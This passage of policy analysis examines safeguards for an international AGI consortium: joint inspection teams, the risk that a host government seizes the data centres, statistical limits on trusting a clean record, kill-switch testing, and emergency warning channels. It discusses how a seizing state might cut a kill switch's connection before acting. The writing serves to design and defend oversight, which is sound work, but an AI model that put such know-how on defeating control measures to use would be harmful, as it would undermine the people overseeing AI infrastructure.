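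The consortium would also have to decide whether members could investigate separately. The Better World Campaign explains that the UN does not let individual governments carry out their own external audits, which could become politically motivated. Separate investigations by consortium members would carry the same risk, but a single monitor could come under the dominant member's influence. One compromise would be a joint team from several founders, whose inspectors would all see the same records and could each publish a dissent.

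### One decisive act

No statistical test would help if a member behaved well for years and then seized the data centres, because a test needs several cases and there might be only one seizure. Forethought considers the possibility that the United States would take full control of the data centres after the project creates AGI. By then the other members would have stopped training frontier models elsewhere, so they would have little to fall back on.

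A clean record offers little reassurance. A thousand days without a seizure would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a constant risk above about 0.3 per cent a day, and a risk of 0.3 per cent a day compounds to about 67 per cent over a year. The risk is also unlikely to be constant, because the temptation would grow as the project neared AGI. A government planning a seizure would also have good reason to behave well beforehand.

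Protection has to come from making the act difficult, which is the intended purpose of the founders' kill switches and the divided model weights in Forethought's design. Finke distinguishes agreements in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure from agreements that depend mainly on reputation. He notes that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain. A state about to take sole control of AGI might care very little about its reputation.

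Inspectors can still use statistics to test the safeguards. If a kill switch works in all 30 of 30 independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail less than about 10 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 successful trials. But a seizure would differ from the trials, because the host government might cut the switch's connection first. A safer design would stop the computers whenever they lost contact with the other founders, although an ordinary network fault could then interrupt the work.

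The monitor would also need warnings that do not depend on averages. A single unexplained copy of the weights, a disabled switch or an inspector refused entry should be enough to trigger one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends emergency channels and whistleblower protection for a project run by the US government. One model is an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In a consortium, the warnings should go directly to all the founders at once, since a government that received them first might be the one carrying out the seizure.
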